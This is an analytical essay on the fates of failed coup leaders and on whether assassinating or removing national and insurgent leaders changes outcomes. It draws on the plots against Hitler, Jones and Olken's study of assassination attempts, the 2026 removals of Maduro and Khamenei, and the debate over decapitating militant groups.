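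Guzmán died in custody on 11 September 2021, aged 86 and one day short of 29 years after his arrest. In the terms used earlier, he was close to a single point of removal for a national insurgency, though the police also captured many of its other leaders. He was not one for the small armed groups descended from Shining Path that still operated in a coca-growing region of the interior when he died, because their leaders had broken with him long before.

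Guzmán stayed in prison even after Fujimori's regime fell in 2000. Most Peruvians, whichever party they supported, remembered Shining Path for massacres and car bombs. Louis-Napoleon and Chávez had staged short risings that killed relatively few people, and many of their compatriots shared their complaints. They were also 38 and 39 when they got out, with most of a political career ahead of them, while Guzmán was already 57 when the police found him.

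### What is known about failed coup leaders in general

These three prisoners are well known because two of them later took power and the third had led an exceptionally deadly war, so their stories cannot show how often imprisoned leaders return to power. Measuring that would require a list of failed coup leaders that records who went to prison, who got out and who later held power. None of the available datasets seems to include one.

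The nearest figure is an estimate that slightly over 60 per cent of conspirators in failed coups between 1950 and 2010 were imprisoned or executed. De Bruin and Sullivan report it without naming the study behind it. Talking Points Memo reports that 40 per cent get off relatively lightly, often with demotion or dismissal, which is probably the remainder of the same estimate. The estimate covers conspirators in general, including many whom nobody would have followed anyway, and it combines prison with execution, although only the prisoners could ever return.

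Other datasets address different questions. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) covers the leaders of 474 coups from 1950 to 2020. It records whether each was a civilian or a soldier, and of what rank, to study the prospects for democracy afterwards. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois records what happened to the deposed leader.

Da Ros and Gehrke (2026), in *How to Bring Authoritarians to Justice*, looked for every former head of government convicted by a permanent civilian court in their own country. They found only eleven cases since 1946 that concerned a coup or a self-coup (an illegal seizure of power by a leader already in office). Their count excludes men like Hitler and Chávez, who had never governed when they made their attempts.

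Even these convictions often did not last. South Korea convicted two former presidents, Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, for a 1979 coup and pardoned them a year after convicting them. Azerbaijan convicted its former prime minister Surat Huseynov in 1999 and pardoned him in 2004. Bolivia's supreme court overturned the verdict against Jeanine Áñez in 2025.

According to Talking Points Memo, failed coup leaders who escape punishment are more likely to make a comeback. That is plausible, but the article gives no numbers, and leniency may explain only part of this. Governments tend to go easy on plotters who have powerful friends or a large following, and those plotters would be more likely to return even if they were punished.

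### Bolsonaro: a conviction under pressure from Congress

Jair Bolsonaro, president of Brazil from 2019, lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by less than two percentage points. According to Da Ros and Gehrke, he presented the heads of the armed forces with a plan to declare a state of emergency, annul the result and have a body of senior officers run a new election. The commanders of the army and the air force refused. The wider plot included plans to assassinate Lula, his vice-president and the Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings in Brasília.

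Brazil's electoral court barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030, and in July 2025 the Supreme Court made him wear an ankle tag and banned him from social media. He broke the rules within weeks, and the court put him under house arrest. On 11 September 2025 it convicted him of an attempted coup and four other crimes and sentenced him to 27 years and 3 months. Da Ros and Gehrke call this the first punishment for a coup attempt in Brazil's history, after more than a dozen earlier episodes ended in success, pardon or amnesty. The United States had imposed 50 per cent tariffs on Brazil and sanctions on the Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes before the trial, but neither prevented the conviction. The court rejected Bolsonaro's appeals that November.

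He has been serving his sentence at home since March 2026 on humanitarian grounds. Estado de Minas' *Dosimetria, indulto e anistia* (2026) describes three ways his punishment could be shortened or ended. Congress could change how courts calculate sentences or pass an amnesty, or the president could pardon him.

The change in sentencing has gone furthest. Congress passed the law in December 2025, Lula vetoed it, and Congress overrode the veto on 30 April 2026. It stops courts from adding together the penalties for a coup and for abolishing democratic rule when both crimes were part of the same events, and it lets prisoners move to a less restrictive prison regime sooner. Judges and lawyers cited by Estado de Minas calculate that Bolsonaro would qualify for day release after 2 years and 3 months instead of about 7 years. Moraes suspended the law in May, a day after it took effect, until the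 full court could review it.

In December Moraes himself voted to uphold the law, arguing that it erases no conviction and so is not a disguised amnesty (The Rio Times, *Four Brazil Justices Back Coup Sentence Law*, 2026). By 6 December a majority of the justices agreed with him (The Straits Times, *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law*, 2026). Voting was due to stay open until 15 December. A final ruling would not by itself shorten Bolsonaro's term, because the court that supervises his sentence would still have to calculate any reduction.

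Bolsonaro's Liberal Party wants to go further than that, with an amnesty. Lula won re-election in October 2026, but the party did very well in the elections to Congress, and its leaders call the amnesty their first priority, according to The Rio Times' *Bolsonaro’s Party Pushes Amnesty in Brazil* (2026). The new Congress takes office in February 2027. The party's president, Valdemar Costa Neto, has also sought a meeting with Lula to negotiate a pardon, which Da Ros and Gehrke had thought unlikely.

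The Supreme Court could still block Bolsonaro's release. In 2023 it annulled a pardon he had granted to a convicted ally, and it might do the same to an amnesty. But that would defy a Congress that can impeach its justices, and the sentencing law suggests that the court would rather accept a partial reduction than oppose any reduction at all. Custody and the ban on his candidacy have so far kept Bolsonaro, who is 71, out of office without weakening his party, roughly as De Bruin and Sullivan's distinction between troops and public support would predict.

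### Yoon: a life sentence under appeal

Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea's conservative president, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 during a dispute with the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly. Lawmakers got past the soldiers surrounding the building and voted the decree down within hours. They impeached him eleven days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. In January, he had delayed his arrest by using the presidential security service to keep investigators out. He was released in the spring, and investigators arrested him again in July.

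On 19 February 2026, less than fifteen months after the decree, a court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading a rebellion. Brazil took more than two and a half years after the attack on Brasília to convict Bolsonaro. Yoon maintains that martial law was a lawful use of his powers. Prosecutors asked for the death penalty again on appeal, and the appeals court plans to rule on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*. He is also appealing a 30-year sentence for sending military drones towards Pyongyang in October 2024.

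A successful appeal in the rebellion case would not free Yoon straight away. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that a separate seven-year sentence became final on 9 July 2026. He received it for resisting arrest, failing to consult the cabinet properly and falsifying the martial law proclamation.

The Supreme Court has since given some indication of how it might treat the main case. On 19 November, in its ruling on the former prime minister Han Duck-soo, it called the martial law decree unconstitutional and illegal, which leaves little of Yoon's main defence, according to Anews' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026). But the court also sent Han's case back for reconsideration, because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to help Yoon when he proposed a cabinet meeting. Yoon's lawyers may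 hope for similar strictness about intent, although it is much harder to argue that the man who issued the decree lacked it.

South Korea's record of pardons gives Yoon more reason for hope than the law does. Chun and Roh were convicted of a coup that succeeded, but they spent only about two years in custody before they were pardoned. Later presidents also pardoned Park Geun-hye and Lee Myung-bak, former presidents imprisoned for corruption. Lee Jae Myung, the liberal rival who won the election to replace Yoon, now holds the power to pardon him. That power will pass to the next president when Lee's term ends in 2030, when Yoon will be 69.

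## The attempts to kill Hitler, and what assassinations of national leaders have changed

Assassination cannot be undone, whereas a court can quash a prison sentence and a president can pardon a prisoner. After 1933, it was also almost the only way Hitler's German opponents had left to stop him. Historians know of several dozen plots to kill him. Those that came closest to succeeding used bombs and failed because of small accidents.

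### Elser's bomb, 8 November 1939

Georg Elser, a carpenter from Württemberg in south-western Germany, decided in 1938 to kill Hitler, Hermann Göring and Joseph Goebbels, hoping to prevent a war. He had some links to communist organisations in the 1920s but acted alone, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Georg Elser (1939)*.

Georg Elser first had to know where Hitler would be. According to *One man against tyranny* (Dash, 2011), the only certain event in Hitler's programme each year was his November speech in Munich to the veterans of the 1923 putsch. Elser went to look at the celebrations in 1938 and found that nobody guarded the beer hall (German Resistance Memorial Center, *Georg Elser and the Assassination Attempt of November 8, 1939*). Over the next year he took a job in a quarry to get explosives, moved to Munich and hid in the hall on more than thirty nights to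 hollow out a pillar behind the speaker's platform. He used clock parts to build a timer that could run for six days.

By the night of the speech, Germany had been at war for two months. Hitler usually spoke until about 10 p.m., but fog kept him from flying back to Berlin, so he had to catch a train. He left at 9:07 p.m., and the bomb exploded 13 minutes later, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The other plot to kill Hitler*. It killed eight people and injured more than sixty.

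Border guards had already stopped Elser as he tried to cross into Switzerland, with a postcard of the beer hall and parts of a fuse in his pockets. The regime didn't believe that a carpenter had managed this alone, and blamed British intelligence. The Gestapo, the secret police, arrested his relatives. The day after the explosion, the SS shot 21 Jewish prisoners at the Buchenwald concentration camp, though they had no connection with the bomb. Elser spent more than five years in custody before the SS killed him at Dachau on 9 April 1945.

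### The officers' attempts of March 1943

Colonel Henning von Tresckow was a senior staff officer of Army Group Centre, the German forces in the middle of the Eastern Front. He had gathered a circle of officers who wanted to overthrow Hitler, some because they knew of the mass shootings of Jews and some because they thought he was losing the war. When Hitler visited their headquarters near Smolensk on 13 March 1943, several officers were ready to shoot him at lunch. Their commander, Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, forbade it, partly because Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had stayed away and might have started a civil war.

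Tresckow tried a bomb instead. He asked Heinz Brandt, an officer on Hitler's plane, to take a parcel to a friend, and said it held two bottles of liqueur. It held captured British plastic explosive, with a fuse in which acid ate through a wire in about half an hour. Tresckow's adjutant, Fabian von Schlabrendorff, started the fuse and handed over the parcel. The bomb failed to explode, and the plane landed safely two hours later.

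Schlabrendorff flew after the parcel the next day and swapped it for real bottles before anyone opened it. According to his postwar account, the acid had dissolved the wire and the firing pin had struck, but the detonator had not gone off. The usual explanation is the cold in the aircraft.

Eight days after the attempt on the plane failed, Rudolf-Christoph von Gersdorff, another of Tresckow's officers, was due to show Hitler round an exhibition of captured Soviet weapons in Berlin. By his own later account, Gersdorff carried explosives with a ten-minute fuse in his coat and intended to die with Hitler. Hitler hurried through the exhibition in a few minutes, and Gersdorff reached a lavatory in time to remove the fuse.

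No reprisals followed, because the Gestapo did not discover either attempt at the time. Tresckow and his friends kept their posts and could try again.

### 20 July 1944

By the summer of 1944 the conspirators had found an assassin with regular access to Hitler. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg was chief of staff of the Replacement Army, which trained troops inside Germany, and he attended conferences at Hitler's headquarters. The conspirators did not expect Hitler's death alone to bring down the regime, so they also planned a coup. They had rewritten Valkyrie, the Replacement Army's official plan for putting down unrest at home, so that the army would arrest the leaders of the SS and the Nazi Party once Hitler was dead.

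On 20 July Stauffenberg took two explosive charges to the headquarters in East Prussia. He had lost his right hand and two fingers of his left in Tunisia, and a sergeant interrupted him while he was setting the fuses, so he armed only one charge and left the other out of his briefcase. He put the briefcase near Hitler and left the room, supposedly to make a telephone call. Brandt, who had unknowingly carried the parcel in 1943, then seems to have pushed the briefcase behind a thick support of the conference table.

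The bomb exploded at 12:42 and fatally injured four of the two dozen people in the room, including Brandt. Hitler survived with burst eardrums, burns and splinter wounds. The table support shielded him, and the thin walls and open windows of the hut let much of the blast escape. If the second charge had been with the first, it would probably have exploded too, even unarmed, and killed him.

Stauffenberg saw the explosion, assumed that Hitler was dead and flew to Berlin. His allies there had waited about three hours for definite news before starting Valkyrie, and they never managed to cut off communications with Hitler's headquarters for long. That evening, Major Otto Ernst Remer's battalion was sealing off the government district for the conspirators when Goebbels put Remer on the telephone to Hitler. Hitler was injured and hundreds of kilometres away, but he could still give orders, and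 Remer changed sides after recognising his voice.

Stauffenberg's superior, Friedrich Fromm, ordered soldiers to shoot him and three others that night, probably in part to hide his own knowledge of the plot. Tresckow killed himself the next day. The regime executed somewhere between 100 and 200 people for their part in the plot, many after show trials, and used it as an excuse to arrest thousands of others. It also punished families, sending Stauffenberg's pregnant wife to a concentration camp and putting their children in a home under new surnames.

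### Operation Foxley and the case for leaving Hitler alive

The British also considered killing Hitler. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), the agency that ran sabotage and supported resistance in occupied Europe, drew up plans in 1944 under the name Operation Foxley. The public learned of them only in July 1998, according to The National Archives' *Hitler assassination plan*. In one version, a sniper in German uniform would shoot Hitler on his daily walk from the Berghof, his house in the Bavarian Alps, to a nearby tea house. In another, agents would poison the water on his train.

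One argument for the plan, according to a Lockdown University lecture on Foxley, was that a shorter war would save the lives of soldiers, sailors and civilians being bombed. Air Vice-Marshal Alan Ritchie, SOE's air adviser, believed that Hitler's personal hold over the Germans kept them fighting.

Ronald Thornley, of SOE's German section, opposed the plan because he thought Hitler was such a poor strategist that he was worth more to Britain alive. Hitler overruled his generals and forbade retreats that would have saved whole armies, and a successor might have fought more sensibly. Thornley also feared that an assassination would make Hitler a martyr and let Germans believe they would have won under him, much as many had blamed traitors for the defeat of 1918. In June 1944 the British chiefs of staff saw almost an advantage, in strictly military terms, in Hitler's staying in command, but on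 wider grounds they wanted him gone as soon as possible.

Thornley's military argument made sense only because the Allied armies were already containing Hitler. A British officer could hardly have called him an asset in 1940. Thornley also gave little weight to how many people would die while the Allies waited. Roughly half of the German soldiers who died in the war died after July 1944, and the killing in the camps continued. A successor probably wouldn't have run the war much better, either. Anderson's *Killing Hitler* describes the Nazi state as a loose confederation of fiefdoms around Hitler, whose leaders constantly struggled for power. If he had been killed, they might have spent the first weeks fighting one another.

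The fear that killing Hitler would make him a martyr is harder to dismiss. The Allies wanted Germans to accept that they had lost, and Hitler's suicide in a ruined capital served that purpose better than assassination by the British would have.

SOE never had to settle the dispute, because Hitler left the Berghof, where the sniper was to shoot him, on 14 July 1944 and did not return. According to Lee's *Operation Foxley* (2022), SOE scrapped the plan on 26 March 1945, five weeks before Hitler killed himself.

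### How Jones and Olken compared hits with misses

Nobody can observe what would have followed Hitler's assassination. Successful assassinations of national leaders are also hard to interpret, because attempts tend to come during wars and other crises, when a country may be about to change anyway. The economists Jones and Olken get around this problem in *Hit or Miss?* (2007; journal version 2009) by comparing successful assassinations with failed attempts. If luck determines whether a bullet hits, the two groups of countries should be alike in every other respect, on average, and any later difference between them should come from the leader's death or survival.

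Jones and Olken started from a list of 2,440 leaders of 187 countries between 1875 and 2004, counting whoever held the most power as the leader, regardless of title. They then searched the archives of three American newspapers for attempts on these leaders' lives. They found 263 in the *New York Times*, another 33 in the *Washington Post* and two more in the *Wall Street Journal*, for a total of 298. They call 251 of these attempts serious because the assassin actually fired the gun or set off the bomb. NBER's summary for general readers, *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), wrongly calls all 298 serious.

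Fifty-nine leaders died, so about three in four serious attempts failed. Guns killed the leader about 30 per cent of the time and explosives only 7 per cent, although explosives killed and wounded far more bystanders. The results of Elser's and Stauffenberg's bombs were therefore typical.

Jones and Olken excluded plots that the authorities uncovered before an attack, as well as coups, which they define as attacks by people who wanted power for themselves. Of the attempts on Hitler described above, only Elser's clearly fits their main sample. The bomb on the plane never exploded, Gersdorff removed his fuse, and the July plotters planned to take over the government.

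The comparison itself is a regression, a standard method for estimating how one quantity varies with another while holding others fixed:

y = β × SUCCESS + γX + ε

Here y is the outcome, such as a move towards democracy. SUCCESS is 1 if the leader died and 0 if he survived, X stands for other known factors, including the type of weapon, and ε is everything the study did not record. The number of interest, β, is the average difference in outcome between countries whose leader died and otherwise similar countries whose leader survived. β measures the effect of the leader's death only if SUCCESS is unrelated to ε.

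### What changed after an autocrat's death

Jones and Olken found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow lawful procedures. Some of the difference was still visible ten years later. They found no such effect in democracies.

They explain the contrast by how much each kind of leader can do alone. A democratic leader faces elections, a legislature and courts, which carry on after he dies. An autocrat may be holding his country's institutions in place himself, and when he dies, someone with other aims or less authority takes over. This explanation depends on the successor being different from the dead leader, whereas a restored copy of a computer program would be the same as the original.

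Assassinations also had opposite effects on small and large wars. Small conflicts intensified more after a leader was killed than after a failed attempt. Somewhat weaker evidence suggests that a leader's death brought large wars closer to an end. Jones and Olken relate the finding on large wars to theories in which leaders fight because their interests differ from those of the population, so a new leader may see less reason to continue. A small conflict has more room to grow, and a sudden vacancy may encourage rebels or rivals to fight harder.

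All these results compare a death with a narrow escape, so a difference could arise because the death made the country more democratic or because the escape made the regime harsher. To separate the two, Jones and Olken compared countries that had an attempt with similar countries that had none. They consider this comparison more speculative, since assassins do not choose countries at random. The deaths appear to account for most of the effect. Failed attempts had modest effects in the opposite direction, making democratic change slightly less likely and perhaps calming small conflicts.

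In an interview for Bunk's *Stop Pretending You Know How This Will End*, Olken said they saw this "tightening of the screws" only in authoritarian countries. The arrests and executions after 20 July 1944 are an extreme example, though the study's rules would probably exclude the plot itself.

An assassin cannot know in advance whether he will succeed, so the expected effect of an attempt is much smaller than the effect of a success. Suppose, for illustration, that killing an autocrat raises the chance of a move to democracy by 10 percentage points compared with no attempt, and that a failed attempt lowers it by 3, which together make up the 13-point gap the study found. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average effect is a quarter of 10 minus three quarters of 3, or 0.25 of a point. If failure did no harm, success would account for all 13 points, and the average effect would be about 3.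 Jones and Olken conclude that attempts make a country's future less predictable but shift it, on average, at most modestly in either direction. Bombs are much less likely to succeed, so a conspirator using one could expect an even smaller effect.

### Was it luck?

Hitler's escape in 1939 fits the study's central assumption that luck largely determines whether an attempt succeeds. Elser had prepared carefully and the timer worked, and the fog that made Hitler leave early had nothing to do with how stable the Nazi regime was. Jones and Olken give two other examples. A bullet fired from 265 feet away hit John F. Kennedy in a moving car, while a grenade thrown at the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin in 1976 bounced off his chest and killed bystanders.

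They also tested the assumption. If success depended on the state of the country, countries where the leader died should have differed beforehand from those where the leader survived. They compared eight characteristics in the year before the attack, including democracy, war, the leader's age and time in office, and energy use as a rough measure of income. Only population differed significantly, at the 5 per cent level. With eight independent comparisons, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will look significant by accident, so this is weak evidence against the assumption.

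The test cannot account for factors that nobody recorded. A regime closer to collapse might also have worse bodyguards or slower doctors, in which case some of the change after a leader's death would have come anyway. Excluding coups reduces this problem, because a coup's success depends much more on the state of the country than an assassination's does. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) finds that successful coups tend to occur in less durable regimes with slower economic growth than failed coups do. If the assassination study had included coups, it would have mixed the effect of killing a leader with the effect of the weakness that let the plotters win.

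Failed attempts that went unreported are a more awkward problem, because a dictatorship can hide a failed attack but rarely the death of its leader. The failures in the data may therefore come disproportionately from public attacks, or from regimes that publicized them as a pretext for arrests. Jones and Olken reply that searching the second and third newspapers turned up few new cases, and that the numbers of attempts and deaths rise and fall together. But all three newspapers were American and probably relied on many of the same reports, so finding little new in the third shows only that the search had nearly exhausted what American newspapers printed.

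Even classifying a leader's death as an assassination takes some judgement. Jones and Olken counted Zia-ul-Haq of Pakistan, who died in a plane crash in 1988, and Boris III of Bulgaria, who died suddenly in 1943, as assassinated, though both deaths may have been natural or accidental. Dropping the two cases made no meaningful difference to their results.

Jones and Olken have put their data and code online. Delatte and Sherstnev (2022), two doctoral students at the University of Southern California, concluded that the study depends on the same assumption about luck. The finding for autocrats seems credible as an average, but it is based on at most 59 deaths over 130 years, too few to draw many conclusions about any particular kind of autocrat.

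### Change in institutions and the end of a danger

Jones and Olken measured whether countries became more democratic, whether later leaders took office lawfully and whether wars grew or ended. They did not measure whether an assassination ended the danger the leader posed. A general might replace a murdered dictator, cancel his planned invasion and rule just as harshly. The danger would be over, but Jones and Olken would record no move to democracy. Or a country might hold its first free election and elect someone who continues the war.

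Research on militant groups is closer to the question of containment. *The war in Iran* (O'Neill, 2026), an article by a former US intelligence officer, reports Jenna Jordan's finding that older, larger and more institutionalised groups survive the loss of a leader better than small, young ones. Patrick Johnston found more evidence that removing leaders helps to end conflicts, but his results also depend on circumstances. O'Neill argues that states are even harder to bring down this way, and notes that Iran named a new supreme leader little more than a week after Ali Khamenei was killed in 2026.

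The Nazi state was six years old when Elser's bomb exploded, but it had a large party, a police apparatus and an heir. Hitler had named Göring as his successor on 1 September 1939, and Göring was not in the beer hall. Göring had tried to avoid war with Britain that August, and he might have sought a settlement in the west instead of attacking France. It is much less clear what he would have done to the Jews of Europe. In July 1941 he signed the letter that authorised Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, to prepare a "total solution" of what the Nazis called the Jewish question, but he was acting as deputy to Hitler, who wanted such a solution.

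## The capture of Maduro and the killing of Khamenei in 2026

Two governments had to replace their leaders in early 2026, and we can see how their successors acted, whereas nobody knows how Göring would have governed if Elser's bomb had killed Hitler. American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February. Both governments survived. Maduro's deputy soon began to cooperate with the United States, whereas Iran, under Khamenei's son, was still at war in December.

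### Maduro: a new president, the same government

Maduro had ruled Venezuela since Chávez died in 2013. Venezuelans woke to bombing at about 1:50 a.m. on 3 January, according to Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026). American special forces took Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, to New York. The two have been in a federal jail in Brooklyn since January (Fisher, *Judge sets June 1, 2027 for trial of Nicolás Maduro, wife*, 2026).

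The legal purpose of the raid was to put Maduro on trial. According to Sözcü's *ABD komandoları villasından kaçırmıştı*, prosecutors accuse Maduro and his wife of trafficking cocaine for 20 years under the protection of Venezuela's army, courts and police. President Donald Trump also had a wider aim, saying on the day of the raid that the United States would run Venezuela until a transition and that American oil companies would move in.

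Venezuela's Supreme Court ordered the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over that same day. Caraota Digital's *¿Quién se queda a cargo en ausencia de Delcy Rodríguez?* points out that the ruling did not specify whether Maduro's absence was temporary or permanent. This omission helped her, because the constitution requires an election within 30 days if a president leaves permanently in the first four years of his term. The National Assembly, led by her brother Jorge, has not settled the question either. Rodríguez has replaced many ministers but has not named a vice-president, so it is unclear who would govern in her absence.

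At first Rodríguez demanded Maduro's release and called him the country's only president, but within days she was offering to work with Washington. She has since passed reforms to attract investors and led a ceremony in Caracas for the 250th anniversary of American independence, attended by the head of the US embassy, according to NTN24's *Delcy Rodríguez encabeza acto de conmemoración de los 250 años de independencia*. The journalist Jon Lee Anderson, quoted in The Rio Times' *Venezuela’s Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026), considers it common knowledge that American officials now run Venezuela.

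Rodríguez has promised elections but set no date. In September she called it irresponsible to hold them before rebuilding the economy, and in October she said that only someone who knew the Venezuelan state deeply could lead the transition, according to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026). The opposition leader María Corina Machado returned from exile on 25 October, but Rodríguez has left her out of the government's talks with its opponents. The Rio Times cites unnamed polls in which Machado would win by at least 30 per cent. Maduro's capture has so far not brought the democracy that some Venezuelans hoped for, and the old government remains in power under American supervision.

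Maduro's trial is due to start on 14 June 2027, two weeks later than first planned, because prosecutors have added a charge of conspiracy to torture. The judge who set that date died in October. His replacement, Analisa Torres, will hear arguments on 17 December about whether Maduro is immune as a head of state. Prosecutors argue that he is not, because Washington has not recognised him as president since 2019 and Venezuela has not claimed immunity for him, according to The Rio Times' *US Prosecutors Say Maduro Has No Immunity* (2026). If Torres dismissed the charges, Maduro might go free, though prosecutors could appeal, according to Diario Las Américas' *30 minutos, el tiempo que tendrán en total los abogados de Maduro* (2026). To return to power, he would then have to displace a former deputy who has Washington's support and whose government has not helped him in court.

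### Khamenei: a new leader whom nobody sees

Khamenei had been supreme leader since 1989, with authority over Iran's armed forces, judiciary and state broadcasting. The strikes that killed him began a much larger attack on Tehran and other cities. Trump said the campaign would destroy Iran's missiles and keep it from building a nuclear weapon, and he urged Iranians to take over their government once the bombing ended. Because killing Khamenei was only one part of a war, it is hard to say what it changed on its own.

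A three-member council ran the country until the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba on 8 March. Official accounts say 59 members attended and 49 voted for him. In a hostile commentary, *Iran's new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again*, Azarmehr (2026) questions whether the footage of the meeting is genuine.

Mojtaba had never held a government post, but observers believed he was second in command of his father's office, according to Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*, an AFP profile. An air strike reportedly wounded him. He has issued only written messages since his appointment, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, acknowledged on 5 December that he still had not met Mojtaba (Los Angeles Times' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile as leaders at Doha Forum* (2026)). In July 1944 Hitler had to speak to Remer by telephone to prove that he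 was alive and in command. But the Iranian state has kept functioning for nine months without its officials releasing even a recording of their leader's voice.

Iran's government functions because other people hold the posts below Mojtaba Khamenei. Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?* lists President Masoud Pezeshkian, who runs the executive, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, and Ahmad Vahidi, who commands the Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army. The council's decisions take effect only when the supreme leader confirms them, so these men still need his approval, or at least the use of his name. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) concludes that a group has been making the decisions since Ali Khamenei's death.

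The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April and on 18 June signed a memorandum on ending the war, but the deal collapsed within weeks over the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. They missed an August deadline for a final agreement. The United States is now blockading Iran's ports, and the two countries still exchange occasional strikes. The naval commander of the Revolutionary Guards says that traffic through the strait has fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)). He has an interest in exaggerating the closure, but The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) also describes a months-long standoff over the strait.

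Trump has claimed that the war removed a "first set" and a "second set" of Iranian leaders and that the third is "very rational". This has some support in the June memorandum and in Pezeshkian's statement in November that Mojtaba had told officials to seek a negotiated end to the conflict. But Araghchi says in Tehran Times' *Araghchi* (2026) that Iran's leader has changed but "our beliefs have not".

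He was talking about nuclear weapons, which Khamenei had forbidden in a religious ruling. Western governments never relied on that ruling. Araghchi says that Iran's policy remains the same, but that Iranians are now debating whether to reconsider it. In early December a leading clerical society declared Mojtaba a marja, a senior authority qualified to issue his own religious rulings, according to Gulf News' *Unseen for nine months*. The strikes, which were supposed to prevent an Iranian bomb, may therefore have removed an obstacle to one.

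### Why the two successors acted differently

Both countries had succession rules, which helps explain why neither government collapsed, but not why one cooperated and the other kept fighting. Neither succession seems to have followed a detailed plan. Venezuela's court avoided the constitution's provision for an election. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that Khamenei had named three clerics as possible successors, and his son was not one of them. If that is right, Iran replaced him quickly because it had a working procedure, not because it followed his choice.

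Iran also has unusually deep institutions. The Guards, the clergy and the elected government each have their own leaders and staff, so officials could fill vacancies even after the strikes had killed many of their superiors. This explains well how Iran kept fighting, but it explains less well the contrast with Venezuela, where the courts, the ruling party and the army also carried on without their president. Rodríguez needed those institutions to deliver what Washington wanted.

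Contacts with the successor before the removal may have mattered more. The Miami Herald reported in October 2025 that Rodríguez and her brother had used intermediaries in Qatar to offer Washington a government without Maduro, which she denied. Even if the report was accurate, she may have cooperated mainly out of fear. The day after the raid, Trump told The Atlantic that she would fare worse than Maduro if she did not do what was right, and American forces had just shown they could capture a president in Caracas.

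Khamenei's death may also have made him a martyr. Mojtaba lost his father and his wife in the war, and he could hardly have begun his rule by surrendering to the people who had killed them. Maduro, by contrast, is alive in a Brooklyn jail, and his successor can treat his fate as a legal matter. But the political scientist Patrick Johnston doubts that martyrdom matters as much as people assume, at least among insurgents. He points out that a leader's own followers often supply the intelligence used to find him, so he may be less popular than he looks, and that militants usually act on calculation as well as emotion. Iran's leaders also acted on calculation, since they signed a memorandum with the United States less than four months after it had helped to kill Khamenei.

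The most convincing explanation is that the two successors faced different choices. Rodríguez could keep her office by cooperating, and she had no way to hurt the United States if she refused. Iran's leaders could close a strait that the world economy depended on, and they had little reason to think concessions would protect them. Araghchi says that Iran had engaged with Washington three times and that war followed each time. American forces stopped bombing Venezuela once they had captured Maduro, but they kept bombing Iran for more than five weeks after Khamenei's death. Two cases are too few to measure how much each difference mattered.

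### The dispute over decapitation

Larger samples exist for insurgencies and terrorist groups, but scholars disagree about what they show. The best-known sceptic is the political scientist Jenna Jordan. Her article *When Heads Roll* (2009) analyses 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004 in which groups lost leaders to arrest or killing. Jones and Olken's total of 298 attacks is the same by coincidence, as they counted attempts on national leaders. Jordan checked whether each group was still active two years after losing its leader. Older and larger groups were more likely to survive, and religious groups were especially resilient.

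She also found that groups which lost their leaders often lasted longer than others. This may be because governments put the most effort into hunting the leaders of strong groups, which would probably have lasted longer anyway.

Jordan later extended her data to more than 1,000 incidents involving 180 groups. According to the *Jordan Book Review Roundtable* (2021), she attributes groups' survival to bureaucracy, popular support and ideology. A group with rules and departments can promote a deputy and continue its routine work. Popular support brings in recruits and money whoever is in charge, and followers who already share an ideology do not need its founder to keep explaining it.

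Two articles published together in 2012 reached more favourable conclusions. Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?*, used Jones and Olken's method of comparing successful attempts with failed ones. He found 118 attempts to capture or kill the top leaders of insurgencies in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, and 46 of them succeeded. A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when the government removed the leader than in a year when it tried and failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win.

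These are large effects, since in an ordinary year only about 9 per cent of campaigns ended and governments won about 5 per cent. But the first effect has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 43 points. Even if the estimate is exactly right, only about one campaign in three ended in the year the leader was removed. Johnston warns that decapitation is no "silver bullet" and works best as part of a wider campaign.

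Johnston's results depend on luck deciding which attempts succeed, and this is less plausible for attempts on insurgent leaders than on presidents in motorcades. Raids removed the leader 64 per cent of the time and bombs only 29 per cent, but a government that can raid a rebel camp may already be winning. When he compared attempts of the same type, the effect on ending campaigns hardly changed. He could not measure the quality of a government's informants, who might help it both to find the leader and to win the war.

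In *Targeting Top Terrorists*, Bryan Price, then a US Army officer, studied 207 terrorist groups between 1970 and 2008 and found that those that lost a leader were significantly more likely to end. He thinks Jordan's two-year limit is too strict, because a group may decline slowly after losing its leader, and he compares her test to judging chemotherapy by its first side effects. The comparison is fair if the aim is to end the group eventually, but it is less reassuring to a government that expects an attack next month.

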